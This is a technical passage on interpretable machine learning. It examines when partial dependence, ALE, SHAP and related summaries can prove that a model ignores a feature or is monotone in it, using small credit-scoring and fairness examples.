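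*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) applies baseline Shapley to language models that classify financial text. Words have no natural numerical order, but some can be ranked, as "strong" is more positive than "weak". Chen and Guo prove that if one word gives at least as high a score as another in every context, its attribution is also at least as high. In a sentence about a company's earnings, "strong" had an attribution of 0.95 and "stable" had 0.57. This agrees with the ranking, but doesn't prove that the model would score "strong" higher in every sentence.

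One of their examples has only four versions of a sentence about a company, with or without the words "AI" and "lending", so it can be checked completely. Adding "lending" raises the predicted probability that the company belongs to the finance sector from 0.16 to 0.82 without "AI", and from 0.03 to 0.33 with it. These two comparisons prove that adding "lending" never lowers the probability in this set. The attribution of 0.48 for "lending" does not prove this, because a gain of 0.98 in one context and a loss of 0.02 in the other would have given the same number.

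## If a feature's summary is flat or zero, does the model ignore the feature?

A model can depend on a feature even if the feature's PD curve is flat or its SHAP value is zero in every row of the data. Zero SHAP values do show that the model ignores the feature if they cover every combination of the features' observed values, including combinations that never occur in the data. Conditional SHAP can also produce the opposite error, assigning nonzero values to features that the model never uses.

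The required property in this section is that the feature has no effect on the model's output. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) measure a model's departure from this property as the largest difference |f(x) − f(x′)| over all pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature. If this maximum is zero, the property holds exactly. If it is no larger than a chosen tolerance, the property holds within that tolerance. PD, ALE and SHAP all report averages instead of this maximum.

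A PD or ALE curve may be flat because opposite effects cancel out. A curve that isn't flat proves that the model uses the feature, provided the required domain contains the inputs used to compute the curve. If the model ignored the feature on those inputs, every difference being averaged would be zero, and the curve would be flat.

### Zero SHAP values on a ring of data

Analysts usually get one importance score per feature by averaging the absolute SHAP values over the rows, so that positive and negative values don't cancel. They then keep the features with high scores. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) list examples from science, including a study of wastewater treatment that picked 4 of 32 features for closer analysis. They ask whether a low score means the model doesn't depend on the feature.

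One counterexample has two features, and all the data lie on a ring in the plane. Along the ring, the function's value changes with both features, yet the first feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly zero at every point, so its score is also zero.

This can happen because interventional SHAP combines feature values from different rows, and many of these combinations lie off the ring. There are no data there, so the researchers were free to choose the function's values. They used a linear program, a standard optimisation method for linear goals and constraints:

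1. Divide the plane into a grid and give the function one value per cell.
2. Require a SHAP value of zero in every cell that contains data. Each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the cell values, so these requirements are linear equations.
3. Maximise the difference between two cells that have the same second feature but different first features.

The method finds counterexamples even on a grid of three by three cells with data in only four of them.

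The four kinds of borrower from earlier sections are enough for a version that can be checked by hand. They are equally common, and the last two columns give the interventional SHAP value of late payments:

| Late payments, account | In the data? | Score | SHAP, original data | SHAP, shuffled data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, new | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, new | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2, new | no | −3 | −2 | −1.5 |
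| 0, old | no | −3 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 1, old | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2, old | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

One more late payment lowers a new account's score by a point and raises an old account's score by a point, but with the original data, the SHAP value for late payments is zero for all four kinds of borrower. Take a new account with no late payments. The partial dependence at zero late payments is −1 and the average prediction is 0.5, a difference of −1.5. The account's own score is 1, and its average score over all observed numbers of late payments is −0.5, a difference of +1.5. The SHAP value is the average of these two differences, which is zero.

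The PD curve for this model is −1, 0, −1. It isn't flat, so it would have shown that the model uses late payments.

### When zero is a proof

As the −2s in the table suggest, the solution is to also check the SHAP values for combinations that nobody has. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove (their Theorem 6) that a function doesn't depend on a feature anywhere on the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of that support. The background data can still be the original rows.

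The converse is easy to show. If f doesn't depend on the feature, every difference in the SHAP formula compares two inputs with the same prediction, so the SHAP value is zero.

The other direction takes a few lines when there are two features. Let m be the average prediction. A SHAP value of zero for x₁ at every combination means that

½ · [PD₁(x₁) − m] + ½ · [f(x₁, x₂) − PD₂(x₂)] = 0,

and therefore f(x₁, x₂) = m + PD₂(x₂) − PD₁(x₁). Now average both sides over the observed values of x₂. The left side becomes PD₁(x₁), by the definition of partial dependence, and the right side becomes a constant minus PD₁(x₁). So PD₁ is constant, and f depends only on x₂. The averaging step needs the equation to hold for each x₁ with every observed x₂, which is why zeros in the data rows alone are not enough.

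With more features, the formula has many more terms. The general proof separates the terms where the feature is known from those where it is unknown. The second part can't depend on the feature. If the SHAP value is always zero, the two parts are equal, so the first part can't depend on the feature either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then use the theory of Lie algebras to show that this is only possible if f doesn't depend on the feature.

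This is a real certificate, but an analyst who can calculate SHAP values for every combination can compare the model's predictions directly with less work. If the box of allowed inputs is wider than the data, the certificate doesn't cover all of it.

### When the values are only close to zero

In practice, a score is rarely exactly zero. Theorem 11 in the same paper covers small scores for a model with d features and predictions between 0 and 1. Both the background rows and the rows to be explained must come from the extended distribution, in which each feature keeps its observed frequencies but varies independently of the others. If the feature's mean absolute SHAP value is then at most ε, there is a function g that doesn't use the feature and satisfies

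E[(f(X) − g(X))²] ≤ d² · ε.

The average on the left is also over the extended distribution, so replacing f with g would change the predictions little on average.

The bound is loose. With ten features and ε = 0.001, it allows a mean squared error of 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A function that always returns ½ has a mean squared error of at most 0.25 for any such f, so the theorem is uninformative here unless ε is below 0.0025. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.01 would require an ε of one millionth. A step in the proof gives a better bound, d² times the mean *squared* SHAP value. This bound guarantees the same typical error if no SHAP value is larger than 0.001 in size.

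Even a tight bound on the average error wouldn't certify that the feature's effect is always within a tolerance of zero. If the feature changes the prediction by 0.5 for one combination in a million, the average hardly changes. And when features are strongly correlated, real applicants may make up only a small part of the extended distribution, so the error for them can be much larger than the average.

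### Shuffling the columns

Calculating exact SHAP values takes too long for most models with many features, so analysts often use KernelSHAP, which estimates them by weighted linear regression on a sample of feature sets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues know of no result on how accurate these estimates are, but their guarantee doesn't depend on one. For KernelSHAP, the bound becomes d² · (ε + η), where η measures how far the estimate is from the one KernelSHAP would approach with unlimited data. They cite earlier work that found this error to be small.

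Analysts don't have rows from the extended distribution, but they can make them:

1. Take the data table and shuffle each column separately, in a random order.
2. Run KernelSHAP on the shuffled table, without changing the software.
3. Average the absolute values for the feature.

Shuffling keeps the values in each column but breaks the links between columns, which creates new combinations. In the borrower example, about a quarter of the shuffled rows are new accounts with two late payments or old accounts with none. The mean absolute SHAP value for late payments rises from 0 to 0.75, so the feature no longer looks unimportant.

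The drawback of drawing each missing feature independently is that the model has to make predictions for even more unrealistic inputs than in ordinary interventional SHAP, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes. The analysts in its study still rated this version the clearest.

Shuffling can therefore cause a false alarm when a requirement covers only the data support. Raskutti and colleagues give the example f = ½x₁ + ½x₂, with data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal. On those data, x₂ alone determines the prediction, so the model satisfies "no effect" for x₁. The model violates that requirement on the extended support, because f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1.

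Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for removing features, since better methods exist. Their result is for people who already use SHAP to remove features.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

A natural requirement for any attribution method is that a feature the model never uses gets zero. This is the dummy axiom. Interventional SHAP satisfies it, so a nonzero interventional value proves that the model uses the feature somewhere among the inputs in the calculation. Conditional SHAP violates it, as Sundararajan and Najmi show with three rows and the model f = y²:

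| Probability | x | y | f = y² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| very small | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| just under ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| just under ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average prediction is about 2.5. In the first row, each feature can be inferred from the other, since x = 5 occurs only with y = 5. If x becomes known first, the expected prediction rises from 2.5 to 25, and x is credited with the full 22.5 increase. If y becomes known first, x is credited with 0. The conditional SHAP value of x is the average of these two credits, 11.25, although x doesn't appear in the formula.

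The same thing happened with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients, using Lasso, a method that sets the weights of less useful features to exactly zero. Only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement kept nonzero weights. Conditional SHAP still attributed part of the model's predictions to the other seven, whereas baseline Shapley gave them zero. The researchers warn that someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it does.

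If features are independent, conditional and interventional SHAP are identical, and the error disappears. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two versions can differ by any factor when features are perfectly correlated. A SHAP value is therefore undefined unless the report names the version used.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a choice between explanations that are "true to the model" and "true to the data". Conditional SHAP is the second kind. Crediting x makes sense if the goal is to learn which measurements carry information about the outcome. But "no effect" is a claim about the model, so the credit is a false alarm when checking that claim.

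### Relevant features with a value of zero

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues more broadly that Shapley values necessarily mislead people about which features matter for a prediction. The paper defines relevance for one prediction at a time. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some sufficient set with no superfluous members.

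The follow-up paper, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva 2023), contains a very small example. Two features can each be 0 or 1, and all four inputs are equally likely. The output is 0 for (0, 0), 4 for (0, 1), and 3 whenever x₁ = 1. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ isn't. But learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 2.5 to 3, and learning it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 3.5 to 3. The two changes cancel, so x₁ gets a Shapley value of 0, while x₂ gets 0.5.

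They found the same fault in a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis. For two of the tree's 768 possible inputs, the type of area the patient lived in was relevant to the diagnosis but had a Shapley value of zero. For 151 inputs, an irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

This is all consistent with Theorem 6. In the small example, the Shapley value of x₁ is −1 at (0, 0), so it isn't zero everywhere. The 0.5 for x₂ isn't a mistake if the question is whether x₂ has any effect, because the model uses x₂ when x₁ = 0. Only the zero for x₁ could mislead a reviewer, and only if the reviewer judges from a single row.

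Some critics object that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that they can't imagine a useful definition of importance that gives zero to the feature that decides the prediction. The objection is partly fair, because SHAP divides a prediction's difference from the average among the features and doesn't look for sufficient sets. But Huang and Marques-Silva also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, early advocates of the method, who claimed in a 2010 paper that the scores would reflect any effect a feature has on the output. The example disproves that claim for single predictions.

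Other researchers have tried to repair the method. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) treats the problem as the failure of a "null" axiom, under which irrelevant features should get nothing, and proposes other measures derived from the Shapley value. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps the Shapley formula but changes the quantity it divides among the features. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still call the standard version a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

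### What "no effect" leaves open for fairness

Suppose a lender proves that a protected attribute has no effect in its model, or leaves the attribute out. Suppose also that 80% of group A but only 20% of group B live in a postcode that adds 10 points to the risk score. The model satisfies "no effect" exactly, yet the postcode adds an average of 8 points for group A and 2 for group B.

Researchers call this approach "fairness through unawareness". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes it as ineffective because other features, called proxies, carry the same information. For example, a name on a résumé or a person's browsing history can reveal gender.

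Conditional SHAP does respond to proxies. If the lender added group membership to the model as an unused input, its interventional SHAP value would be zero for everyone, but its conditional value would be 1.5 for members of group A and −1.5 for members of group B. The conditional values would wrongly suggest that the model uses group membership, but they would reflect a real difference between the groups' scores.

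Searching for proxies one feature at a time isn't enough. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features, from complex ones, which are sets of features that reveal the attribute together. For example, two groups might answer "yes" equally often to each of two yes-or-no questions, but people in group A always give two different answers and people in group B always give the same answer twice. Both answers together identify a person's group with certainty, even though either answer alone gives no information about it.

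Under a stricter test, which Raskutti and colleagues call proxy fairness, a feature fails if it reveals anything about the attribute beyond what the other features reveal. Both questions in this example fail, but the test misses duplicates. If the data contain a postcode and a district name that always go together, neither reveals anything about the attribute that the other doesn't, so both pass.

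Raskutti and colleagues also show that common definitions of fairness require different kinds of irrelevance. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the group. Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same true outcome. Counterfactual fairness requires predictions to stay the same if the group changed, along with everything the group influences. "No effect" guarantees none of these, and requiring it can make them harder to meet. The lender could equalise the two groups' average scores by subtracting 6 points from everyone in group A, but the model would then depend on the group.

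## Under what conditions does a global summary prove the property?

A global summary proves that a model is monotone in a feature if the model's structure prevents that feature from interacting with any other, and the plot shows the feature's whole effect. PD, ALE and SHAP dependence plots then all show the same curve, and every prediction follows it. Finding no interactions in a sample of rows isn't enough.

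### One curve for everyone

Suppose the model has the form

f(x) = g(xⱼ) + h(x₋ⱼ),

where g depends only on feature j and h only on the other features, which may interact among themselves in any way. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, call such a model additive in xⱼ. If two inputs differ only in feature j, h is the same for both and cancels:

f(x′) − f(x) = g(x′ⱼ) − g(xⱼ)

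So if g never decreases, f is monotone in feature j, and if g is constant, feature j has no effect on f. In the earlier example of ten features with ten values each, checking g takes nine comparisons instead of nine billion.

All three tools recover g:

- **PD:** The average of g(v) + h(x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) over the rows is g(v) plus the average of h, which doesn't depend on v.
- **ALE:** Every row in interval k has the same difference, g(zₖ) − g(zₖ₋₁). Adding these up from the left gives g(zₖ) − g(z₀).
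- **Interventional SHAP:** Revealing feature j replaces the average of g with g(xⱼ) and leaves the part from h unchanged, whichever other features are already known. Every term v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) is therefore g(xⱼ) minus the mean of g over the background data. The weights add up to 1, so the SHAP value is the same number.

Correlation does not distort the curve here, because h cancels even for the impossible applicants on which PD runs the model. Friedman (2001), who introduced PD in *Greedy Function Approximation*, notes that the curve then describes the feature's effect completely.

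M plots and conditional SHAP don't reliably recover g when features are correlated. For example, the earlier model 100x + y is additive, but the conditional SHAP value of y falls as y rises.

*SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (Mayer, 2022) proves that the SHAP dependence plot of an additive feature in a boosted trees model is its PD curve shifted up or down, for both interventional and tree-path SHAP. The proof assumes that any tree that splits on the feature splits on nothing else, and this assumption is necessary for the tree-path version. The earlier tree that splits on late payments and then on income is additive in late payments, because having many late payments always adds 1, but its tree-path SHAP values still have the wrong sign.

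Mayer illustrates the result with 82,017 synthetic workers' compensation claims. In a model with no interactions, being female raises the logarithm of the predicted cost by about 0.32 with everything else fixed. This raises the predicted cost itself by about 38% for every claim, whatever the worker's age or pay.

If the model is additive, a fall in the PD curve also proves that everyone's prediction falls, whereas it usually proves only that someone's does. Friedman used an additive model to predict the incomes of 9,409 shopping-mall customers. Its PD curve for age peaks at 45–54, so the model would predict a lower income for any customer moved from that age group to the next if only their age group changed.

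### The plot has to show every step of g

The argument is about g, but a plot shows g at only some of the feature's values. PD shows it at the grid values, ALE at the ends of the intervals, and SHAP at the values that occur in the data. Any of these plots can miss a decrease in g between two plotted values. The plotted values must also cover the feature's whole range in the required domain, including the extremes that some software leaves out by default.

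Features with few values are easy. Age in Friedman's data has only seven codes, so seven points show all of g.

For trees, the threshold-based grid described earlier is enough. Mayer's additive model has 484 trees with one split each. Even if they all split on the same feature, 485 values would show every step.

To prove that a smooth g never decreases by checking its slope at grid values, an analyst also needs a limit on how fast the slope can change. Suppose that limit is M per unit and the grid values are δ apart. Every point between them is within δ/2 of a grid value, so if the slope is at least Mδ/2 at every grid value, it is never negative in between. M has to come from the formula for g because it can't be read off the plot. If g is a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces, an analyst can check the sign of the slope on each piece exactly.

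Any single ICE curve is enough for this check. In *pdp*, Greenwell (2017) mentions software that fixes the other features at typical values instead of averaging over rows, and notes that for additive models the resulting curve has the same shape as the PD curve. This method needs only one model run per grid value.

### When effects multiply

Now suppose that f(x) = g(xⱼ) · h(x₋ⱼ). The PD curve is g(v) times the average of h, so it recovers g up to a constant factor. Friedman lists this as another case in which PD describes the effect completely, because every ICE curve is a multiple of the same g. But the multiple can be negative:

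f(x′) − f(x) = [g(x′ⱼ) − g(xⱼ)] · h(x₋ⱼ)

Let g be the number of late payments, and let h be 2 for three quarters of applicants and −1 for the rest. The average of h is 1.25, so the PD curve at zero to three late payments is 0, 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75. For the quarter of applicants with h = −1, the scores at those points are 0, −1, −2 and −3.

A rising PD curve proves monotonicity here only if h keeps the same sign on the whole required domain. The proof also works if h is always negative, because that flips the PD curve and every ICE curve together.

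Each step of the ALE curve is the change in g times the average of h in that interval. If the features are correlated, this average varies between intervals and distorts the curve, so ALE recovers the shape of g only when feature j is independent of the others, as Apley notes. PD recovers it whether or not feature j is independent. If h is positive, the distortion doesn't affect monotonicity, because each step keeps the sign of the change in g.

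A SHAP dependence plot doesn't recover g, because each plotted value is g(xⱼ) minus its mean, multiplied by an average of h that differs from row to row. This is why the earlier plot for x₁ · x₂ fell even though the model was monotone.

### Knowing that a feature is additive

The strongest evidence of additivity is the way the model was built. A generalised additive model, like the credit scorecard described earlier, is a sum of functions of single features. Boosted trees with one split each also form such a sum, because each tree uses only one feature.

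Using an additive model can reduce accuracy. Friedman measured prediction error relative to the best constant prediction. For the shopping-mall data, the additive model's error was 0.60, and the largest trees reduced it only to 0.59. For a second data set, on the chemistry of 13,317 garnets, the additive model's error was 0.58, and trees with one more leaf reduced it to 0.48.

A developer can also make only some features additive. XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, accepts interaction constraints, lists of features that may appear together on a branch. Mayer's second model used these constraints to keep two of its ten features additive, the date and whether the worker was female. The SHAP plots for those two ran exactly parallel to the PD curves, while the plots for the other features showed vertical scatter.

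Suppose two constraint lists overlap, one with features 0 and 1 and the other with features 1, 3 and 4. *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* reports that XGBoost's documentation wrongly suggested that features 0, 1 and 3 could then share a branch. The source code requires all features on a branch to come from a single list. A feature that is alone on its list is additive under either reading.

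A reviewer can use a short program to read the stored trees instead of trusting the settings. If every tree that splits on the feature splits on nothing else, the model is additive in that feature. If some trees mix features, the model may or may not be additive in it, because interactions in different parts of a model can cancel, as Friedman and Popescu point out.

### Why the main curve of an explainable boosting machine is not enough

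An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds terms for selected pairs of features to the single-feature curves:

f(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Analysts can see the whole model by plotting every term, but the main curve fⱼ is only part of the feature's effect. Let x₁ and x₂ be −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and let f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂. The main curve for x₁ rises from −1 to 1. But when x₂ is −1, f equals −x₁, so it falls from 1 to −1 as x₁ increases.

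A pair term viewed alone can wrongly suggest that a model is not monotone. *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models* uses the formula x₃ + x₄ + x₃x₄, with both features between −1 and 1. Its slope in x₃ is 1 + x₄, which is never negative, so the formula is monotone, even though the pair term x₃x₄ decreases as x₃ increases whenever x₄ is negative. The monotonicity requirement applies to the full model, and the paper's EBMs often violated it even though they were trained on data generated by monotone formulas.

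Together, the plots contain enough information to settle the matter. When feature j rises from v to v′, the prediction changes by

fⱼ(v′) − fⱼ(v) + Σₖ [fⱼₖ(v′, xₖ) − fⱼₖ(v, xₖ)].

Each bracket depends on a different feature xₖ. These features vary independently on a box of allowed inputs, so the minimum of the sum is the sum of the brackets' minimums. An EBM's terms are step functions, so a program can find each minimum in a finite table and add these minimums to the change in the main curve. If the total is never negative for neighbouring steps of feature j, the model is monotone in that feature on the box. If the total is negative for any pair of neighbouring steps, the xₖ values that minimise the brackets give a counterexample.

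### Probabilities and log-odds

Many classifiers are additive on one scale but not on another. A logistic model adds up the features' effects on the log-odds, or logit, and then converts the sum s to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If a change in one feature adds 1 to the log-odds, it raises the probability from 1.8% to 4.7%, or from 50% to 73%, depending on the starting point. The feature therefore seems to interact with all the others on the probability scale.

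The conversion always rises with s, so a model that is monotone on one scale is monotone on the other. A PD curve of probabilities is also valid if the log-odds are additive in the feature, because when g rises, every applicant's probability rises, and so does the average. But the curve does not have the shape of g, and where all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, a fall in g can look flat.

Analysts need to compute SHAP values on the log-odds scale, because on the probability scale each value also depends on the row's other features. They should check which scale their software uses. *Partial dependence plots*, an older page of scikit-learn's user guide, notes that a classifier's plot may show either a probability or the model's raw decision score.

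Models with a log link, such as Mayer's, add effects on the logarithm of the prediction, so the effects multiply on the original scale. The other factor is an exponential, which is always positive, so these models automatically meet the condition for the multiplicative case.

### Measuring interactions

When the structure doesn't settle the question, analysts measure how strongly a feature interacts. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic is a common choice:

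Hⱼ² = Σᵢ [f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − PDⱼ(xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) − PD₋ⱼ(x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)]² / Σᵢ f(x⁽ⁱ⁾)²

Here PD₋ⱼ is the partial dependence on all the other features together, and each function is shifted to have a mean of zero. If f is additive in feature j, the two PD functions add up to f and H is zero.

The converse fails. Let two yes-or-no features always agree in the data, with "no, no" and "yes, yes" equally common, and let the model give these scores:

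| | Second feature: no | Second feature: yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First feature: no** | 0 | 5 (not in the data) |
| **First feature: yes** | 4 (not in the data) | 2 |

Changing the first feature from no to yes adds 4 points in one column and subtracts 3 in the other. The PD curve rises from 2.5 to 3, and H is zero. H is zero for any four scores in this table as long as the two observed scores differ, because the formula measures the fit only at the observed rows.

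H can also be tiny when violations are rare. Suppose each late payment adds 1 point to the scores of 999 in 1,000 applicants and subtracts 5 points from the score of the other one. If zero to three late payments are equally common and the other features independently give the scores a standard deviation of 10 points, H² is about 0.0004. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) note in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that it is generally unclear what counts as a high or low value.

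The version of H for pairs of features has a further problem because it divides by the variance of the pair's own joint effect. Shrinking a feature's main effect can therefore raise H while the interaction stays the same, as Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) showed in *REPID*. For a boosted model in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), the statistic missed the true interaction and was highest for two pairs of irrelevant features. This is probably because irrelevant pairs have almost no joint effect, so even a trace of interaction makes up a large share of it. Friedman and Popescu had already suggested dividing by the variance of the whole model to avoid this.

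"Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles" proposes comparing the H statistic with its values in models refitted to artificial data without interactions. This tests whether an interaction exists in the world, which doesn't matter for certifying a model.

ICE curves check additivity more directly. If a feature is additive, its ICE curves are parallel, and centring makes them coincide. Goldstein and colleagues stress that no PD curve can show this by itself. In the table above, one ICE curve goes from 0 to 4 and the other from 5 to 2, which reveals the interaction that H did not detect. The error analysis by Heiß and colleagues implies a test that needs less computation. If centred PD curves from two samples of rows differ, the feature interacts with another feature.

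Szepannek (2019), in *How Much Can We See?*, measures how much of the variation in a model's predictions a PD curve reproduces:

Υ = 1 − Σᵢ [f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − PDⱼ(xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)]² / Σᵢ [f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − f̄]²

where f̄ is the average prediction. This isn't a measure of additivity. Szepannek fitted a random forest to data from 5x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, a formula without interactions, and got 0.786 for x₁ and 0.356 for x₂. Neither is close to 1, because the measure counts the other feature's effect as unexplained.

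### Separate curves for separate regions

If a feature interacts with others, an analyst can divide the data into regions where it interacts less and draw a curve for each region. REPID splits the data on the other features, as a decision tree would, and chooses splits that make the centred ICE curves within each region as similar as possible. In a simulation with 500 rows, three splits produced four regions and removed 97.5% of the spread among the curves.

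In an example with real data, a random forest predicted survival on the Titanic, and its global PD curve for age fell until about 20 and then levelled off. The regional curves showed a steep fall for men in the lower classes but a slight rise up to age 30 for some groups of women. If the required property were that predicted survival never rises with age, that rise would prove a violation, because each regional curve is an average of ICE curves and can rise only if at least one of them does. The splits removed only 64% of the spread, so the regional curves could hide further exceptions.

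Herbinger, Wright and colleagues extend the method to several features at once and to ALE and SHAP plots. They prove that if the splits can use every feature involved in the interactions, enough splits reduce the spread to zero. But a region with a single row always has zero spread, so zero spread alone is limited evidence. The researchers expect users to stop splitting much earlier, because many small regions are hard to interpret.

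### How much spread does monotonicity allow?

Monotonicity doesn't require parallel curves. Suppose that at some point the slope of every ICE curve is within d of the slope of the PD curve. Then

ICE slope ≥ PD slope − d,

so if the PD slope is at least d everywhere, no ICE curve falls. With a PD slope of 1 and ICE slopes between 0.5 and 1.5, d is 0.5 and the condition holds. In the 80/20 example, the PD slope is also 1, but the minority's slope is −3, so d is 4.

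The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The earlier monotone model, which adds 5 points for 20% of applicants and nothing for the others, also has a PD slope of 1 and a d of 4. Counting only slopes below the average fixes this, because the largest shortfall is then 1.

A standard deviation can't simply replace d, because one slope among n rows can lie as many as √(n − 1) standard deviations from the average. For 1,000 rows that is about 32, so a plot of the average slope and the slopes' standard deviation rules out falling curves among those rows only if the standard deviation is below about 3% of the average.

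If an analyst finds d by listing the ICE slopes, the condition adds nothing, because the list already shows whether any are negative. The condition is useful when d is a limit built into the model. In an EBM, for instance, d could be the most that the pair terms can change in one step, and the main curve would replace PD.

### Why sampled rows don't cover the domain

Suppose one branch of a boosted model subtracts 3 points per late payment for applicants who are under 25, self-employed and homeowners. For everyone else, each late payment adds 1 point. If the data contain no self-employed homeowners under 25, the PD curve rises in a straight line, all the ICE curves are parallel, H is zero, REPID detects no spread, and the slope condition holds with d = 0. The model still violates monotonicity on any domain that includes such applicants.

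Interventional SHAP might detect the branch, because it combines feature values from different rows. More data would help only if it included such applicants. Reading the trees would reveal the branch, because their structure determines the model's output for every input, observed or not.

The table lists what each tool can establish about monotonicity. "Complete" means the plot shows every step of g over the feature's range in the required domain.

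| Tool | Condition | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PD, ALE or interventional SHAP plot that never falls | Additive in the feature by construction; complete plot | The model is monotone in the feature |
| Tree-path SHAP plot that never falls | Every tree that splits on the feature splits on nothing else; complete plot | The model is monotone in the feature |
| PD curve that never falls | Multiplicative; other factor keeps one sign on the domain and its average isn't zero; complete plot | The model is monotone in the feature |
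| Main curve of an EBM | None | None about the full model |
| Main and pair terms of an EBM | Worst-case sum is never negative at any step | The model is monotone on the box |
| PD slope and a limit d | d limits the deviation of every slope on the domain; PD slope is at least d everywhere | The model is monotone in the feature |
| Parallel ICE curves and a PD curve that never falls | Sampled rows and grid values only | No fall for those rows between those values |
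| H-statistic of zero | Measured on data rows | None; the feature may still interact |
| Regional PD curve that never falls | Additive within the region by construction; complete plot | The model is monotone within that region |
| Fall in a PD, ALE or regional PD curve | The domain contains the inputs used | The model is not monotone |

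## Could a better summary of predictions certify any model?

No summary computed from a feasible number of predictions can certify every model. A model with 60 yes-or-no features can violate monotonicity at a single combination of feature values, and someone who only runs the model has to try that combination to find the violation. Access to the model's weights can help a great deal, but no known method is fast for every neural network.

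### One curve fits many models

Let

f = x₁ + A · x₁ · (x₂ − ½),

where A is a constant, x₁ is never negative, and x₂ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of x₁. The slope in x₁ is 1 − A/2 when x₂ is 0 and 1 + A/2 when x₂ is 1. These two slopes always average 1, so the PD curve for x₁ is the same straight line for every A. The model is monotone in x₁ only if A lies between −2 and 2.

| A | Slope if x₂ = 0 | Slope if x₂ = 1 | PD slope | Monotone in x₁? |
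| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 100 | −49 | 51 | 1 | No |

A summary certifies a property only if every model that could have produced it has the property. This line does not certify the property, because a model without it could have produced the same line. Nor does the ALE curve, which is the same line because the features are independent.

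More plots help in this example, because the PD curve for x₂ has a slope of A times the mean of x₁, which reveals A. But that slope disappears if the effect of x₁ depends on two features together. Suppose the model has another feature x₃, also 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the others, and x₂ in the formula is replaced with u, which is 1 if x₂ and x₃ differ and 0 if they agree. Whatever the value of x₂, u is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the PD curve for x₂ is flat. The curve for x₃ is flat for the same reason. Even a two-way PD plot of x₁ and x₂ shows only the slope of 1 for x₁.

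The same trick works with any number of features. Let u be 1 if an odd number of k such features equal 1. Every PD plot that leaves out at least one of the k features is the same for all values of A. A plot of x₁ and all k features would reveal A, but it is just a table of the whole model.

### What one attribution can show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for methods that explain single predictions. It covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if a row's attributions add up to the model's prediction for that row minus the average prediction over the baseline data. It is linear if, in an additive model, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own term. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

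For example, two models might score borrowers using only their number of late payments. The first adds 1 point for each of the first four late payments and subtracts 1 point for each one after that. The second adds 0.6 points for every late payment. Both give a borrower with five late payments a score of 3 and a borrower with none a score of 0. If the baseline is the borrower with none, any complete method must give late payments an attribution of 3 in both models for the borrower with five. But a sixth late payment would lower that borrower's score in the first model and raise it in the second.

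Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist in a rich enough class of models. For any behaviour near an example, rising or falling, and any attribution value, the class contains a model with both. If a rule for recognising falling models from the attribution flags every falling model with a probability of at least 90%, it also flags some rising model with a probability of at least 90%, so flagging 90% of models at random would do just as well.

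"Rich enough" means that the class includes simple functions made of straight pieces, which neural networks of modest size can represent. The baseline data must also contain values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where the attribution shows the direction of the effect. But even for models as simple as a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for a range of baselines.

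The same theorem applies to the question of whether a model ignores a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. In a rich class of models, that inference is not guaranteed to be correct.

The theorem concerns one attribution for one example, so it does not contradict the earlier results on SHAP dependence plots. A plot with a point for every number of late payments would distinguish the two models above, because the first model's points peak at four. The theorem is also consistent with the sign test. A negative SHAP value at the feature's highest value proves that the model violates monotonicity somewhere, whereas the theorem concerns the model's behavior near one particular example.

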